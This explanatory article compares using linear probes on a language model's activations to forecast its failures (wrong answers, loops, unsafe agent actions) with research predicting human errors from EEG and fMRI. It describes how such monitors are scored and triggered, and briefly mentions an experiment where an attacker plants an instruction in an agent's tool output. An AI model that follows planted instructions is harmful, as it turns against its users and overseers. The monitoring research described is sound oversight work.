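# Forecasting an AI model's mistakes from its internal activations, compared with forecasting human errors from brain activity

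## What it means to forecast a mistake, and how forecasts are scored

Forecasting an AI model's mistakes from its internal activations means using a small classifier to estimate, from the numbers a language model computes while it runs, whether the model is about to fail. The failure may be a wrong answer, an invented fact, or an action that is unsafe or ineffective. Since the early 2000s, neuroscientists have similarly searched recordings of people's brain activity for changes that come before an error. Researchers in both fields fit statistical classifiers to large sets of internal measurements, and they can easily mistake a signal that accompanies an error for one that precedes it.

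### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The word "Colosseum" is four tokens in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*), though other models split text differently. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the vector, partly by drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens but never on those of later ones. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. The model uses the last layer's vector to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so a 500-token reply takes 500 passes.

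The pick usually involves chance, so the same model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. One attempt at one task is called a run, and a forecast, strictly speaking, is about a particular run. Chance also limits how accurate a forecast can be, because when a failure depends on one unlucky draw, the activations beforehand can reveal at most how probable that draw is.

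The text so far and the model's fixed weights completely determine the activations. Gao (2026) therefore states formally in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that, given everything the model has read, the activations carry no additional information about the outcome. They can still be very useful, because the model has already extracted patterns that a simple classifier could not find in the text by itself. A brain recording, by contrast, can contain information about a person's state that no observer could have worked out from the person's behaviour.

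### Linear probes

The usual classifier is a linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced it as a tool for studying what the layers of a neural network do. To build one for forecasting, researchers collect many runs, label each as a failure (1) or a success (0), save the activations at a chosen layer, and fit a logistic regression to them. With h for the activation, the probe computes

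score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a comparison of probes for detecting lies by language models, uses the same formula for its baseline. The list w contains one weight for each number in h, and w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. Adding b shifts the total up or down, and the sigmoid function σ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of 3 gives about 0.95, and a total of −3 gives about 0.05. Training adjusts w and b to minimise a penalty of −log(score) for each failure and −log(1 − score) for each success, so confident errors add the most to the penalty.

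The labels determine what a probe is trained to detect. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied responses that fall into endless repetition. They wanted a probe that fires ahead of time, so they labelled every token as positive from 256 tokens before the loop onward. If the positive labels had started at the loop itself, the probe would have been trained to recognise loops already in progress.

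A probe gives a score for every token, so judging a whole text requires a rule for combining the scores. Averaging them dilutes a brief signal in a long text. Taking the highest score preserves the signal but gives a harmless text more chances to exceed the threshold for being flagged.

Probes are attractive mainly because they need little extra computation. The model computes its activations anyway, and the probe adds one weighted sum. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed about as well as a full language model given the same task, with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation, and the work informed probes that Google now runs in Gemini. These probes work the same way as probes that forecast a model's own errors, but they classify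 the user's request instead.

### Recording the human brain

Research on human error relies largely on three recording methods.

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure the weak electrical fields that arise when large groups of neurons fire together. It tracks changes from one millisecond to the next, but the skull and scalp blur the fields, so it can locate their source only to within centimetres.

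Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields of the same neural currents with very sensitive sensors outside the head. It is as fast as EEG and usually better at locating the source of the activity, because bone and skin barely distort magnetic fields.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, by tracking the changes in blood oxygen that occur when neurons become more active. It has a spatial precision of millimetres, but it is slow. The blood response peaks six to eight seconds after the neural activity according to Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics and human brain*, or three to six seconds after it according to *Brain-computer interface*, a review for clinicians.

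An EEG recording of a single moment is noisy, so researchers often align many recordings to the same event, such as a keypress, and average them to cancel out the noise. The average can show that brain activity before errors differs from activity before correct responses, but the difference may be far too small to predict any one response. Forecasting one particular response, called single-trial prediction, is harder and corresponds to monitoring a running model.

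Williams and Henson (2018), in *Recent advances in functional neuroimaging analysis for cognitive neuroscience*, add two cautions about brain scans that also apply to probes. A classifier must be tested on data independent of its training data, or its measured accuracy will be too high. And above-chance accuracy shows only that the information is present in the recording, not that the brain uses it. Similarly, a probe may forecast failures from a pattern that plays no part in causing them. Such a probe can still work as an alarm, but there is less reason to expect the pattern to hold when conditions change.

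### Kinds of mistake, and what a monitor can do about them

A wrong answer, to a mathematics problem for example, can be clearly judged at the end, but it is often unclear where the mistake began, since the model may recover from an early bad step. An invented fact appears in particular words, such as a made-up name or date, so an annotator can mark the token where it starts. Unsafe or failing actions arise when a model works as an agent, meaning that software carries out the commands the model writes, such as editing files, sending messages or buying things. In one of Gao's experiments, an attacker plants an instruction in the tool output that an agent receives, and the monitor has to predict whether the agent will follow it.

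The onset of a failure is the token or step at which it begins. Onset is easy to time when a person presses the wrong key, but for a model it is partly a matter of convention. De Negri and colleagues put the onset of a loop at the first token of its first cycle, before any reader could see that the text would repeat, and they point out that placing the onset later would make every alarm look earlier. They had Claude Sonnet 5, a language model, mark the onsets, and human reviewers left 74% to 92% of them unchanged, depending on which model had written the text.

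A monitor consists of a score, a threshold and a rule for raising an alarm. De Negri and colleagues distinguish three tasks it may serve:

- Response classification gives one verdict on the finished response. The verdict can keep a bad answer from the user or send it for checking, but the model has already produced the failure.
- Failure detection raises an alarm once the failure is under way, which can limit the damage.
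- Early warning raises an alarm before the onset. Only here is there time to stop or redirect the model before any of the failure exists.

The best-known error signal in the human literature, the error-related negativity (ERN), is used to detect errors rather than forecast them. It is a dip in the EEG over the front and middle of the scalp that appears about 50 to 100 milliseconds after a person makes an error, according to the review *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014). Related signals appear when a machine misinterprets a user's intention. In experiments where people steered a cursor by EEG, classifiers distinguished the brain's response to a wrong move from its response to a right one with about 80% accuracy on single trials. That is accurate enough to undo a wrong move, but it is still detection because the signal follows the error.

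### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC

Two rates describe a monitor at a given threshold. The detection rate is the share of failures in which it raises an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy cases in which it does so. Lowering the threshold raises both. Researchers who want a single figure across all thresholds mostly report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half:

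AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of a failure and S⁻ that of a success. Suppose two failed runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three successful runs score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six pairs of a failure with a success, and the failure has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

An AUROC depends on which pairs of runs go into it. A pooled AUROC compares runs of many different tasks, so it can be high merely because some tasks are harder than others. A within-task AUROC compares only failed and successful runs of the same task by the same model.

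An AUROC computed over whole responses doesn't measure when the alarm came. De Negri and colleagues cite an example from medicine, a 2024 evaluation by Fahad Kamran and colleagues of the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.87 over all predictions, 0.62 over predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, over those made before clinicians had begun to order tests or treatment. The model's scores seem to have partly reflected doctors' existing suspicion of sepsis. Similarly, a monitor can get a high AUROC even if it flags a language model's error only after the error is visible in the text.

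A false-alarm rate also needs a unit, such as per token or per run, because a monitor that checks a run repeatedly has many chances to go off by mistake. Gao calculates that if each check of a healthy case has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm after n checks is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 40% after ten checks and 64% after twenty. Real checks within one run are rarely independent, which usually makes the increase smaller, but a false-alarm rate per token still means something very different from the same rate per run.

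### How many alarms are true

Someone who receives an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be right. The answer depends on the base rate, which is how common failures are among all cases. In the data of De Negri and colleagues, loops made up between 0.2% and 10.7% of responses, depending on the model and the set of prompts. With p for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate,

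share of alarms that are true = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p)).

Doctors call this quantity the positive predictive value, and Altman and Bland (1994) give the same formula in medical terms in *Diagnostic tests 2*. Their example is a liver scan. In a study where three quarters of the patients had abnormal livers, 88% of the positive scans were right. If only a quarter of patients had abnormal livers, 45% of the positive scans would be right.

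For a language model, take a monitor that catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of healthy runs. Such a monitor would normally have an AUROC above 0.9, and most papers would present it as a success. Over 10,000 runs it does the following:

| Base rate of failure | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
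| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.2% | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |

The top row resembles a laboratory test set balanced between failures and successes. At a base rate of 1%, more than five out of six alarms from the same monitor are false. Even a monitor that caught every failure would be right in only 17% of its alarms. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%. Accuracy is also misleading at this base rate, because a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time.

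Whether 15% is good enough depends on what the alarm triggers. Flagged runs are still fifteen times as likely to fail as the average run, which may well justify a quick second check but would be a poor reason to abort hours of work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists warning, pause, rollback and shutdown as possible responses, and describes choosing a threshold as a trade-off between false alarms, which reduce users' trust, and misses, which let harmful actions go ahead.

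### Lead time in seconds and in tokens

Lead time is how far ahead of the onset the first alarm comes. Researchers measure it in seconds for people and in tokens for models, or in turns when an agent alternates between writing commands and receiving results. Tokens don't convert to seconds at a fixed rate. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) reports a speed of more than 1,000 tokens per second for that coding model, while *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* gives 78.1 for DeepSeek's flagship. A lead of 200 tokens would therefore last at most a fifth of a second on OpenAI's model and over two and a half seconds on DeepSeek's. Faster chips would shorten these times without changing the model's activations or text. The length of an agent's turn varies even more, since a single command may finish at once or run for an hour.

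It is more useful to ask whether the lead time is long enough to intervene. Models differ fundamentally from people in this respect, because software can pause a model between two tokens for as long as a check takes and then let it continue from exactly the same state. A lead of a few tokens can therefore be enough, provided the monitor runs in step with the model and can halt it. The intervention must come before something irreversible happens, such as the user reading the sentence or the agent sending its message.

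Nobody can pause a person in this way. The equipment has to record the signal, a computer has to classify it, and the person has to notice the warning and react, all while the task goes on. A signal 100 milliseconds before a keypress may be of great scientific interest but leave no time for these steps. Recording with fMRI leaves less time still, because when neural activity changes ten seconds before an error, the scanner's signal takes several of those seconds to peak.

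## Slow changes in brain activity before human errors

Early research on human error mostly examined the brain's response to a mistake, such as the ERN, or the last second or two before one. Since 2008, several studies have found differences in brain activity that begin much earlier, up to 20 or 30 seconds before a person presses the wrong button or misses a signal. If some errors develop this gradually, there might be time for a warning. Nearly all of these studies compare averages over many trials and do not try to predict errors on single trials.

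### A thirty-second drift in the flanker task

The longest lead time comes from Eichele, Debener and colleagues (2008), in *Prediction of human errors by maladaptive changes in event-related brain networks*. Thirteen people aged 22 to 29 did the flanker task, a standard way to provoke mistakes, in an fMRI scanner. On each trial, arrows called flankers appear first, and 80 milliseconds later a central arrow appears between them, pointing left or right. The person presses the button on the side the central arrow points to, as fast as possible. On half of the trials, called incompatible, the flankers point the opposite way from the central arrow and so prime the wrong hand. Participants who responded slowly saw a prompt to speed up. Over about 400 trials, they made roughly 35 errors each, an error rate of 8% to 9%.

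A scanner records a signal from thousands of small volumes of brain at once. The team reduced this mass of data with independent component analysis, which approximates the table of measurements Y (one row per moment, one column per location) by a product of two smaller tables:

Y ≈ T × M.

Each row of M is a map of brain regions, and the matching column of T tracks how active that map was over time. The algorithm finds maps that are as statistically independent as possible, so researchers don't have to choose the regions in advance.

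The blood response to one trial is still under way when the next trial begins, so the responses overlap. Deconvolution separates them. It treats a component's time course y(t) as a sum of copies of one response shape h, each starting at the time t₁, t₂, … of a trial:

y(t) = a₁·h(t − t₁) + a₂·h(t − t₂) + … + noise.

The researchers estimated h from the data and then solved for the amplitudes a₁, a₂ and so on. This gave them one amplitude per trial for each component, which they could line up around the errors.

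Four components together predicted errors, and they showed two simultaneous changes. Each trial normally suppresses activity in the default mode network, a set of regions that are more active at rest than during demanding tasks, but this suppression weakened before errors. Meanwhile, activity declined in frontal regions that help sustain effort on a task. The conference abstract *Prediction of human errors by maladaptive changes in brain networks* places the first change in the precuneus, at the back of the brain near the midline, and the second in the right lateral and medial superior frontal lobe. Both trends began about 30 seconds before the error. Once participants noticed a mistake or saw the prompt to speed up, the trends stopped and the pattern reset.

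The linear trends start 30 seconds before an error, but a useful prediction comes later. O'Connell and colleagues, whose own experiment is described below, summarise the finding as activity that predicted errors 6 seconds ahead. The team that reported the trends found them in recordings it had already analysed for a 2005 paper on error monitoring, so the experiment was not designed to test for a drift.

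Tom Eichele cautioned in HealthDay's *Brain Patterns Predict Mistakes* (2008) that the pattern does not come before every error and is not the only cause of errors. An error was 50% more likely when the pattern was present than when it was absent. Participants erred on at most 9% of trials overall, so they erred on at most 13.5% (1.5 × 9%) of trials with the pattern. An alarm triggered by the pattern would therefore have been false at least 86% of the time.

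### Rising alpha power before missed targets

EEG doesn't depend on blood flow, so it offers an independent check. In *Uncovering the Neural Signature of Lapsing Attention* (2009), O'Connell, Dockree and colleagues gave 21 people a task that is easy for a minute but hard to keep up. A patterned square changed every 800 milliseconds. About every nine seconds on average, one pattern stayed for 1,120 milliseconds, and the participant had to press a key. Everyone had spotted every long pattern in a short practice session, but over ten blocks of about three minutes each, they caught only 64%, with individual scores ranging from 37% to 85%. Since the long patterns were easy to perceive, the misses were probably lapses of attention.

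The researchers compared brain activity in the 30 seconds before misses and before hits. The clearest difference was in alpha power, the strength of brain rhythms between 8 and 14 cycles per second, which tends to increase when a person rests or disengages. Alpha power over the back of the head rose before misses but stayed level before hits. The difference became visible about 20 seconds before the target.

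Two other signals changed later. The P3, a positive wave about 300 milliseconds after each pattern change, was smaller before misses, most reliably in the last three to four seconds. The contingent negative variation, a slow negative wave that builds up as a person anticipates an event, differed between hits and misses only during the target. Visual processing seems to have been unaffected throughout. The square flickered 25 times a second, and the brain's response to the flicker measured 1.857 microvolts before hits and 1.858 before misses. O'Connell and colleagues concluded that control of attention decays slowly, and that performance suffers only once the decay affects the processes that track the task.

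The evidence for a rise in alpha is stronger than the evidence for when it starts. A test over the whole 30 seconds showed that alpha developed differently before hits and misses (p < 0.01). To find when the difference began, the researchers tested 19 overlapping time windows separately and counted a difference as reliable at p < 0.1, a lenient threshold that they justified on the grounds that this step was exploratory. Fourteen consecutive windows met the threshold, far more than the two or so expected by chance, but neighbouring windows share data and tend to pass or fail together. The difference could well have begun several seconds earlier or later than the estimated 20 seconds before a miss.

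Other experiments partly agree. *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit*, a review from January 2026, describes a study of a long monitoring task in which alpha power rose about 10 seconds before missed targets, half the lead that O'Connell and colleagues found. In another study in the review, alpha before the stimulus predicted errors in a prolonged Stroop task, in which the meaning of a colour word can conflict with the colour of its print. Mazaheri and colleagues (2009) used MEG to study failures to withhold a response. Alpha power was higher before these failures, as was power in the mu rhythm, which has a similar frequency but arises over the brain's movement areas. Their result covers only the period just before the stimulus, so it supports the link between alpha and errors but not a 20-second drift.

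*Applications of EEG indices for the quantification of human cognitive performance*, a systematic review, cites work by Kim and colleagues on nuclear power plant safety that found the opposite link, with higher alpha power when participants answered correctly. They measured alpha during the answers rather than before them, and interpreted it as a sign of relaxation. A monitor with a fixed alpha threshold would therefore have to be recalibrated for each kind of task.

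### A control signal that weakens over easy trials

A larger EEG study points to a different source of error-prone periods. In *Mal-adaptation of event-related EEG responses preceding performance errors*, Heike Eichele, Juvodden and colleagues (2010) recorded 70 people during 1,000 flanker trials each. Tom Eichele and one other team member also co-wrote the 2008 study, so this is not a fully independent replication, but the participants and the recording method were new.

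The researchers used independent component analysis to isolate a signal over the front and middle of the scalp that responds to conflict and to errors. They focused on its N2, a negative wave that peaked about 316 milliseconds after the stimulus and was larger on incompatible trials. They first used regression to remove the effects of the current trial's type, of repeated stimuli or responses, and of the error itself. They then fitted

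r(k) = Σ m(j) · e(k − j) + noise, for j from −5 to 5,

where r(k) is what remained of the signal on trial k, and e is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct response. The value m(−3), for example, is the average deviation three trials before an error. Fitting all eleven values together keeps the after-effects of one error from contaminating the run-up to the next.

The N2 shrank by 0.07 microvolts per trial over the five trials before an error. On the last of these it was 0.34 microvolts weaker than expected. Each trial took about 1.3 seconds, so the trend covered six or seven seconds, much less than the 30 seconds in the fMRI study. The change was also small compared with the brain's response to an error, which was about eleven times as large in the same component. Some participants may not have shown the trend at all. The test statistic (t = 4.11 for 70 people) implies that the standard deviation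 across participants was about twice the average effect. If the individual values followed a bell curve, roughly three in ten participants would have had a measured shift in the opposite direction, though noise in each person's estimate accounts for some of that.

As the trend developed, participants sped up by 2.5 milliseconds per trial, and easy (compatible) trials became more common. These made up half of the experiment but 63% of the trials before errors, and 82% of errors fell on hard (incompatible) trials. Heike Eichele and colleagues therefore explain the drift as over-adaptation. After several easy trials, a person expects another, puts in less effort and responds faster, which makes an error more likely if the next trial is hard. On this account, the brain's control system is saving effort as it normally does, and this occasionally leads to a mistake because the trials come in random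 order.

### Attention that turns inward

The more familiar explanation is that people's attention wanders from the task to their own thoughts. The default mode network is central to this explanation because it is active when people think about themselves, their memories or their plans.

Two earlier studies supported this idea before the 30-second finding. In *The neural bases of momentary lapses in attention*, Weissman, Roberts and colleagues (2006) scanned people who saw a large letter made of small ones, such as an H built from S's, and had to identify either the large letter or the small ones. When people responded slowly, activity in the anterior cingulate and the right prefrontal cortex, which help control attention, was already reduced before the letters appeared. Once the letters appeared, the default mode network was less suppressed than usual and the sensory response was weaker.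 Li and colleagues (2007) found greater default mode activity before errors in the stop-signal task, where people respond quickly to one signal but must hold back if a second signal follows.

*Neural markers of errors as endophenotypes in neuropsychiatric disorders*, a 2013 review, combines such findings into a cycle. Thoughts unrelated to the task gradually interfere with performance until the person makes an error. The error draws attention back to the task, and the brain suppresses the default mode network again on the next trial. The cycle also fits people's tendency to respond faster before an error and more slowly after it. In O'Connell and colleagues' task, however, people didn't notice their misses, so those errors would not have drawn their attention back.

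The review also warns that these changes are not specific to errors, and comparing the experiments supports this. Weissman and colleagues defined lapses as slow responses, most of which were correct. Hedden and Gabrieli explain in *Attention Must Be Paid* that participants could compensate for poor preparation with extra effort after the letters appeared, which took longer but avoided mistakes. In the flanker task, errors are typically fast. The same weakened suppression of the default mode network therefore precedes both slow correct responses and fast wrong ones, so an error forecast based on it would flag both.

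In a more recent experiment, Godwin and Schumacher (2023) had people respond to a steady beat in a scanner and asked them from time to time what they had been thinking about. Default mode activity was higher during off-task thought. When people reported inattention instead, activity was higher in parts of the anterior cingulate and the inferior frontal cortex. Default mode activity thus seems to accompany mind-wandering, but a person can also stop paying attention without thinking about something else. Andrillon, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting lapses of attention with sleep-like slow waves*, studied both mind-wandering and these episodes of "mind blanking". They investigated whether lapses come from sleep-like slow brain waves that occur while a person is awake.

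### Fatigue, speed and the delay in blood flow

A slow trend before errors could reflect fatigue rather than a drift of attention. People tire as a session goes on, which may change both their brain activity and their error rate. Errors would then be more common in late trials, so average brain activity before errors would differ from the average before correct responses, even if nothing unusual happened in the 30 seconds before each error.

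General fatigue doesn't explain these results well. O'Connell and colleagues found that performance fell within each three-minute block but didn't decline significantly across the ten blocks. Although they matched hits and misses for the time since the previous target, they report no matching for position within the block. Alpha might therefore have been somewhat higher before misses because more misses came late. Alpha was flat before hits, though, and a steady rise within blocks should have appeared there too. In the 2008 flanker study, the reset after a noticed error is also hard to explain by fatigue, which doesn't vanish in a few seconds.

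Response speed is a more serious complication. If people respond faster and faster before errors, the brain changes may only accompany that speeding up. Heike Eichele and colleagues removed the immediate effects of trial type and repetition and still found a weaker N2, but they attribute it to the recent sequence of easy trials. If they are right, an observer who knew that sequence and the person's response times could make much the same forecast without an EEG. *Predicting attentional lapses using response time speed in continuous performance tasks* (Shelat, Schooler and Giesbrecht, 2024) reviews experiments in which patterns of response times alone preceded both errors and reports of mind-wandering, including some that used these patterns to trigger events in real time. A brain signal would be worth the equipment only if it improved on forecasts from response times, and a difference between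 averages does not show that it does.

A scanner study from 2013, *Neural Activity Changes Associated with Impulsive Responding*, separated speed from brain activity more directly. Participants pressed a key for frequent stimuli and had to withhold the press for a rare one. Faster presses predicted errors, as in the earlier work, but activity in the brain regions that tracked the speed of the presses did not decline significantly before errors. The researchers suggest that the earlier tasks involved conflicting responses more often and so relied more on the frontal regions that had shown a decline. If they are right, the frontal decline found in 2008 may occur only in tasks like the flanker task.

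Errors might also follow brief random fluctuations in brain activity. Britz and Michel (2010) proposed this for the Stroop task in *Errors can be related to pre-stimulus differences*. They found that the pattern of electrical activity across the scalp was different before the stimulus on error trials. Both explanations could be true, since a slow drift could make a person more vulnerable to a random fluctuation. This would help explain why the 30-second pattern often occurs without an error following, and why many errors occur without the pattern.

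The slow fMRI signal is a bigger problem for some findings than for others. Hedden and Gabrieli point out that it prevents firm conclusions about cause in the study by Weissman and colleagues, where the events were only moments apart. A trend over 30 seconds is less vulnerable, because the lag can only make a change appear later, so the response to an error would not appear before the error itself. Deconvolution could still assign part of one trial's response to neighbouring trials if the assumed response shape were inaccurate. The alpha results help most with these timing problems, because they show a change on a similar timescale in a signal without this lag.

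### From averages to individual errors

O'Connell and colleagues averaged between 42 and 49 stretches of recording per participant to obtain their curves. They suggested that feedback on alpha could serve as an early warning system against critical lapses, but they did not build one or report a detection rate or false-alarm rate for individual misses. The task was designed to produce many misses, and participants missed 36% of targets.

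Even twelve years later, few researchers had used such signals to predict the outcome of individual trials. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* (2021) identifies only three previous studies that had come close.

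## The last second before a human error

A slow drift can at best identify a stretch of several seconds in which an error is more likely. Researchers have also looked for briefer signals that single out one response, either on the trial before an error or in the last few hundred milliseconds before the wrong press. They have found several, mostly by comparing averages, but these vary between tasks and sometimes reverse.

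### A positive wave on the previous trial

Correct responses evoke a small negative wave that resembles the ERN, which suggests that the brain checks all its responses. *Errors are foreshadowed in brain potentials associated with action monitoring* (Ridderinkhof, Nieuwenhuis and Bashore, 2003) proposes that this checking sometimes lapses, and that a lapse on one trial could lead to an error on the next.

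Seven men aged 18 to 25 did 500 trials of a flanker task in which they had to press the button opposite to the central arrow's direction, which made errors more common. The researchers compared correct responses that came just before an error with those that came just before another correct response. Over the first 100 milliseconds after the press, the signal at the front of the scalp averaged 4.62 microvolts when the next response was an error and 2.75 when it was correct. The researchers named this difference the error-preceding positivity. Given the pace of the task, it appeared about 1.5 to 2.5 seconds before the error.

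The men responded about 15 milliseconds faster on the trials before errors, and this difference alone could have altered the signal. So the researchers paired each of these trials with a comparison trial that had nearly the same response time, and they still found the positivity. But the pairing left an average of only 21 trials of each kind per person, and seven people is a very small sample.

### Signals during preparation

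Other differences appear while a person is preparing the response that turns out to be wrong. Ora, Sekiguchi and Miyake (2015), in *Dynamic scalp topography reveals neural signs just before performance errors*, recorded ten people doing an attention test that required distinguishing the letter d with two dashes from similar symbols. They too compared responses of equal speed. On error trials, the signal over the front and middle of the scalp was more positive about 30 milliseconds after the symbol appeared, and the signal towards the back of the head was more positive at about 160 milliseconds. A typical response took about 460 milliseconds, so both differences came well before the press. The first came too early to result from seeing the symbol. Ora and colleagues suggest that it reflects brain activity from before the symbol appeared, since people could anticipate the trials, which started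 every three seconds.

In *An Action-Independent Role for Midfrontal Theta Activity Prior to Error Commission*, Estiveira, Dias and colleagues (2022) studied theta power, the strength of rhythms between 4 and 7 cycles per second, over the front and middle of the scalp. Twenty people saw a face that indicated whether to respond and in which direction, then a shape that indicated whether to press a key or move their eyes. Between 300 and 100 milliseconds before the response period began, theta power was 0.69 decibels (about 15%) lower ahead of errors than ahead of correct responses. After errors, it was 0.97 decibels (about 25%) higher than after correct responses. The pattern was similar for keypresses and eye movements, so it does not seem to depend on the muscles involved.

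The difference in theta before errors is less certain than the one after them. Its standard error was 0.30 decibels, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.3 decibels. Because the difference changes sign, a monitor would have to treat low theta as a warning that an error was coming and high theta as a sign that one had just happened.

### Errors that have already begun

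Some of the signals closest to an error are probably part of the error itself. Pianists are useful to study here because they make occasional mistakes in long, well-practised sequences of movements. *Error monitoring in musicians* (Maidhof, 2013) reviews experiments in which trained pianists played fast passages without seeing their hands. In 2009, teams led by Ruiz and by Maidhof each found that the EEG over the front and middle of the scalp was more negative just before wrong notes than before correct ones. The difference appeared 70 to 20 milliseconds before the wrong note when the notes were about 125 milliseconds apart, and earlier, 150 to 80 milliseconds before, when they were about 360 milliseconds apart.

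Ruiz and colleagues also found the negativity when the piano was silent, so the sound of the wrong note could not have caused it. The pianists struck wrong keys more softly than correct ones, and slightly late. When they played with both hands and one hand erred, both hands were late but only the wrong keystroke was softer. Maidhof proposes that the brain predicts the result of a movement from its own motor command, notices that the result will be wrong, and tries to hold the finger back. If so, the signal comes before the wrong sound but after the wrong movement has started. Whether it counts as an early warning or as failure detection then depends on whether the error is taken to begin with the sound or the movement. Maidhof also notes that nobody had yet compared wrong notes with correct notes played equally late, so the difference in timing may have contributed to the negativity.

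Muscle recordings show more directly how early an error begins. *Errors and Action Monitoring* (Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq, 2020) reviews tasks in which people press a button with the left or right thumb. Sometimes electrodes over the thumb muscles pick up a burst of activity in the wrong thumb that is too weak to press the button, and the person then presses correctly with the other thumb. People consciously notice only about a third of these partial errors.

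In these tasks, at least 70 milliseconds pass on average between the start of muscle activity and the button press. When the wrong thumb presses the button, the burst in its muscle starts as steeply as in a correct response but weakens after about 30 milliseconds, as if the brain had tried to stop it. The ERN begins about 35 milliseconds after the muscle activity starts, before the button registers the error, and peaks after the press. A patient without normal sensory feedback from her body also had a large ERN, so the ERN does not depend on feeling the movement. This supports Maidhof's view that the brain can detect an error from the motor command alone.

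Vidal and colleagues report that people stopped 93% of wrong muscle activations before pressing the button when they aimed for accuracy, and 71% when they aimed for speed. A monitor that raised an alarm at every burst of muscle activity in the wrong thumb would catch almost every wrong press about 70 milliseconds ahead. But a wrong press would follow only 7% of its alarms when people aimed for accuracy, and 29% when they aimed for speed.

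The rate of correction also varies independently of the number of wrong activations. In one experiment, children aged 8 or 12 made almost three times as many errors as young adults (9.7% against 3.5%), yet both groups stopped about three quarters of their wrong activations. Patients with Parkinson's disease, by contrast, made more errors when they took dopamine medication, entirely because they corrected fewer wrong activations. A forecast of overt errors would therefore have to account for both how often the wrong response begins and how well the person is currently correcting it.

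### How the signals change with the task

In *Error-preceding brain activity* (2005), Hajcak, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues tested how far the error-preceding positivity generalises. The team included two of the three researchers who discovered it. They recorded 14 students doing a flanker task and reanalysed recordings from two earlier experiments, one in which 40 people did a Stroop task and one in which 20 people had to respond to an arrow's colour and ignore its direction.

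All three experiments showed a positivity on the trial before an error, but its timing differed:

| Task | Time between trials | When the positivity was reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Flanker | About 2 seconds | 0 to 100 milliseconds after the press |
| Stroop | 2 to 2.4 seconds | 0 to 200 milliseconds |
| Coloured arrows | 5.3 to 5.7 seconds | 100 to 400 milliseconds |

A classifier that used only the first 100 milliseconds, where the signal was first found, could easily miss it in the third task. Hajcak and colleagues suggest that the signal may have been delayed there because people responded with two hands on a keyboard instead of two fingers on a mouse. The positivity in the third task preceded errors by more than five seconds, which is somewhat encouraging for forecasting. But in the flanker task, the researchers found no reliable difference two trials before an error.

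All these tasks involve conflict between two possible responses. Masaki, Murphy and colleagues (2012) designed a task with very little conflict in *Foreshadowing of Performance Accuracy by Event-Related Potentials*. Nineteen people responded to an arrow that nearly always alternated between up and down, which meant switching hands. On about 5% of trials the arrow repeated its direction, and people pressed the wrong button on half of these.

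The error-preceding positivity did not appear. Averaged over the five trials before the arrow repeated, the positive wave was slightly smaller before errors (2.5 microvolts) than before correct responses (2.9). Masaki and colleagues suggest that people were gradually putting less effort into the task, and that signals before errors may be task-specific. A monitor that treated a large positive wave as a warning would have tended to flag correct responses here instead of errors.

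One part of the earlier finding still held. On the last trial before the repeated arrow, the negative wave just after the start of muscle activity was weaker before errors than before correct responses of the same speed (1.7 against 2.6 microvolts). Without matching for speed, the negative wave over all five trials was slightly stronger before errors, so the choice of comparison trials can reverse the apparent direction of the effect.

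Masaki and colleagues also suggest that the trials before errors may have looked more positive in the older studies because more of them were easy. In a flanker task, errors are more likely after an easy trial, and easy trials evoke a smaller negative wave than hard ones. This explanation doesn't fit the original data well. Ridderinkhof and colleagues analysed only hard trials, and Hajcak and colleagues included easy trials but had similar numbers of hard trials before errors and before correct responses.

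Another possible explanation is over-adaptation to easy trials, which *Mal-adaptation of event-related EEG responses preceding performance errors* proposed for the slower trend in the N2. Some of the same researchers developed it further in a modelling study, *Error-preceding brain activity reflects (mal-)adaptive adjustments of cognitive control* (2012). If they are right, the signal depends on the order of easy and hard trials, so there is no reason to expect it in a task without that mix.

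The other measures are no more consistent. Estiveira and colleagues note that theta rose during preparation for a successful response in some earlier studies and fell in others. Errors can also be faster or slower than correct responses. They are faster in the flanker task, but pianists' wrong notes come late, and wrong keypresses in Estiveira and colleagues' experiment took 533 milliseconds on average, compared with 445 for correct ones.

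### Predicting individual misses

The three earlier attempts to predict errors on single trials reached accuracies of at most 62%, 63% and 72%, according to *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*. Guessing would have given 50%, 55% and 59%, so they beat guessing by 8 to 13 percentage points. The paper's own method beat guessing by 15 points and learns mainly from correct trials, which are much easier to collect than errors.

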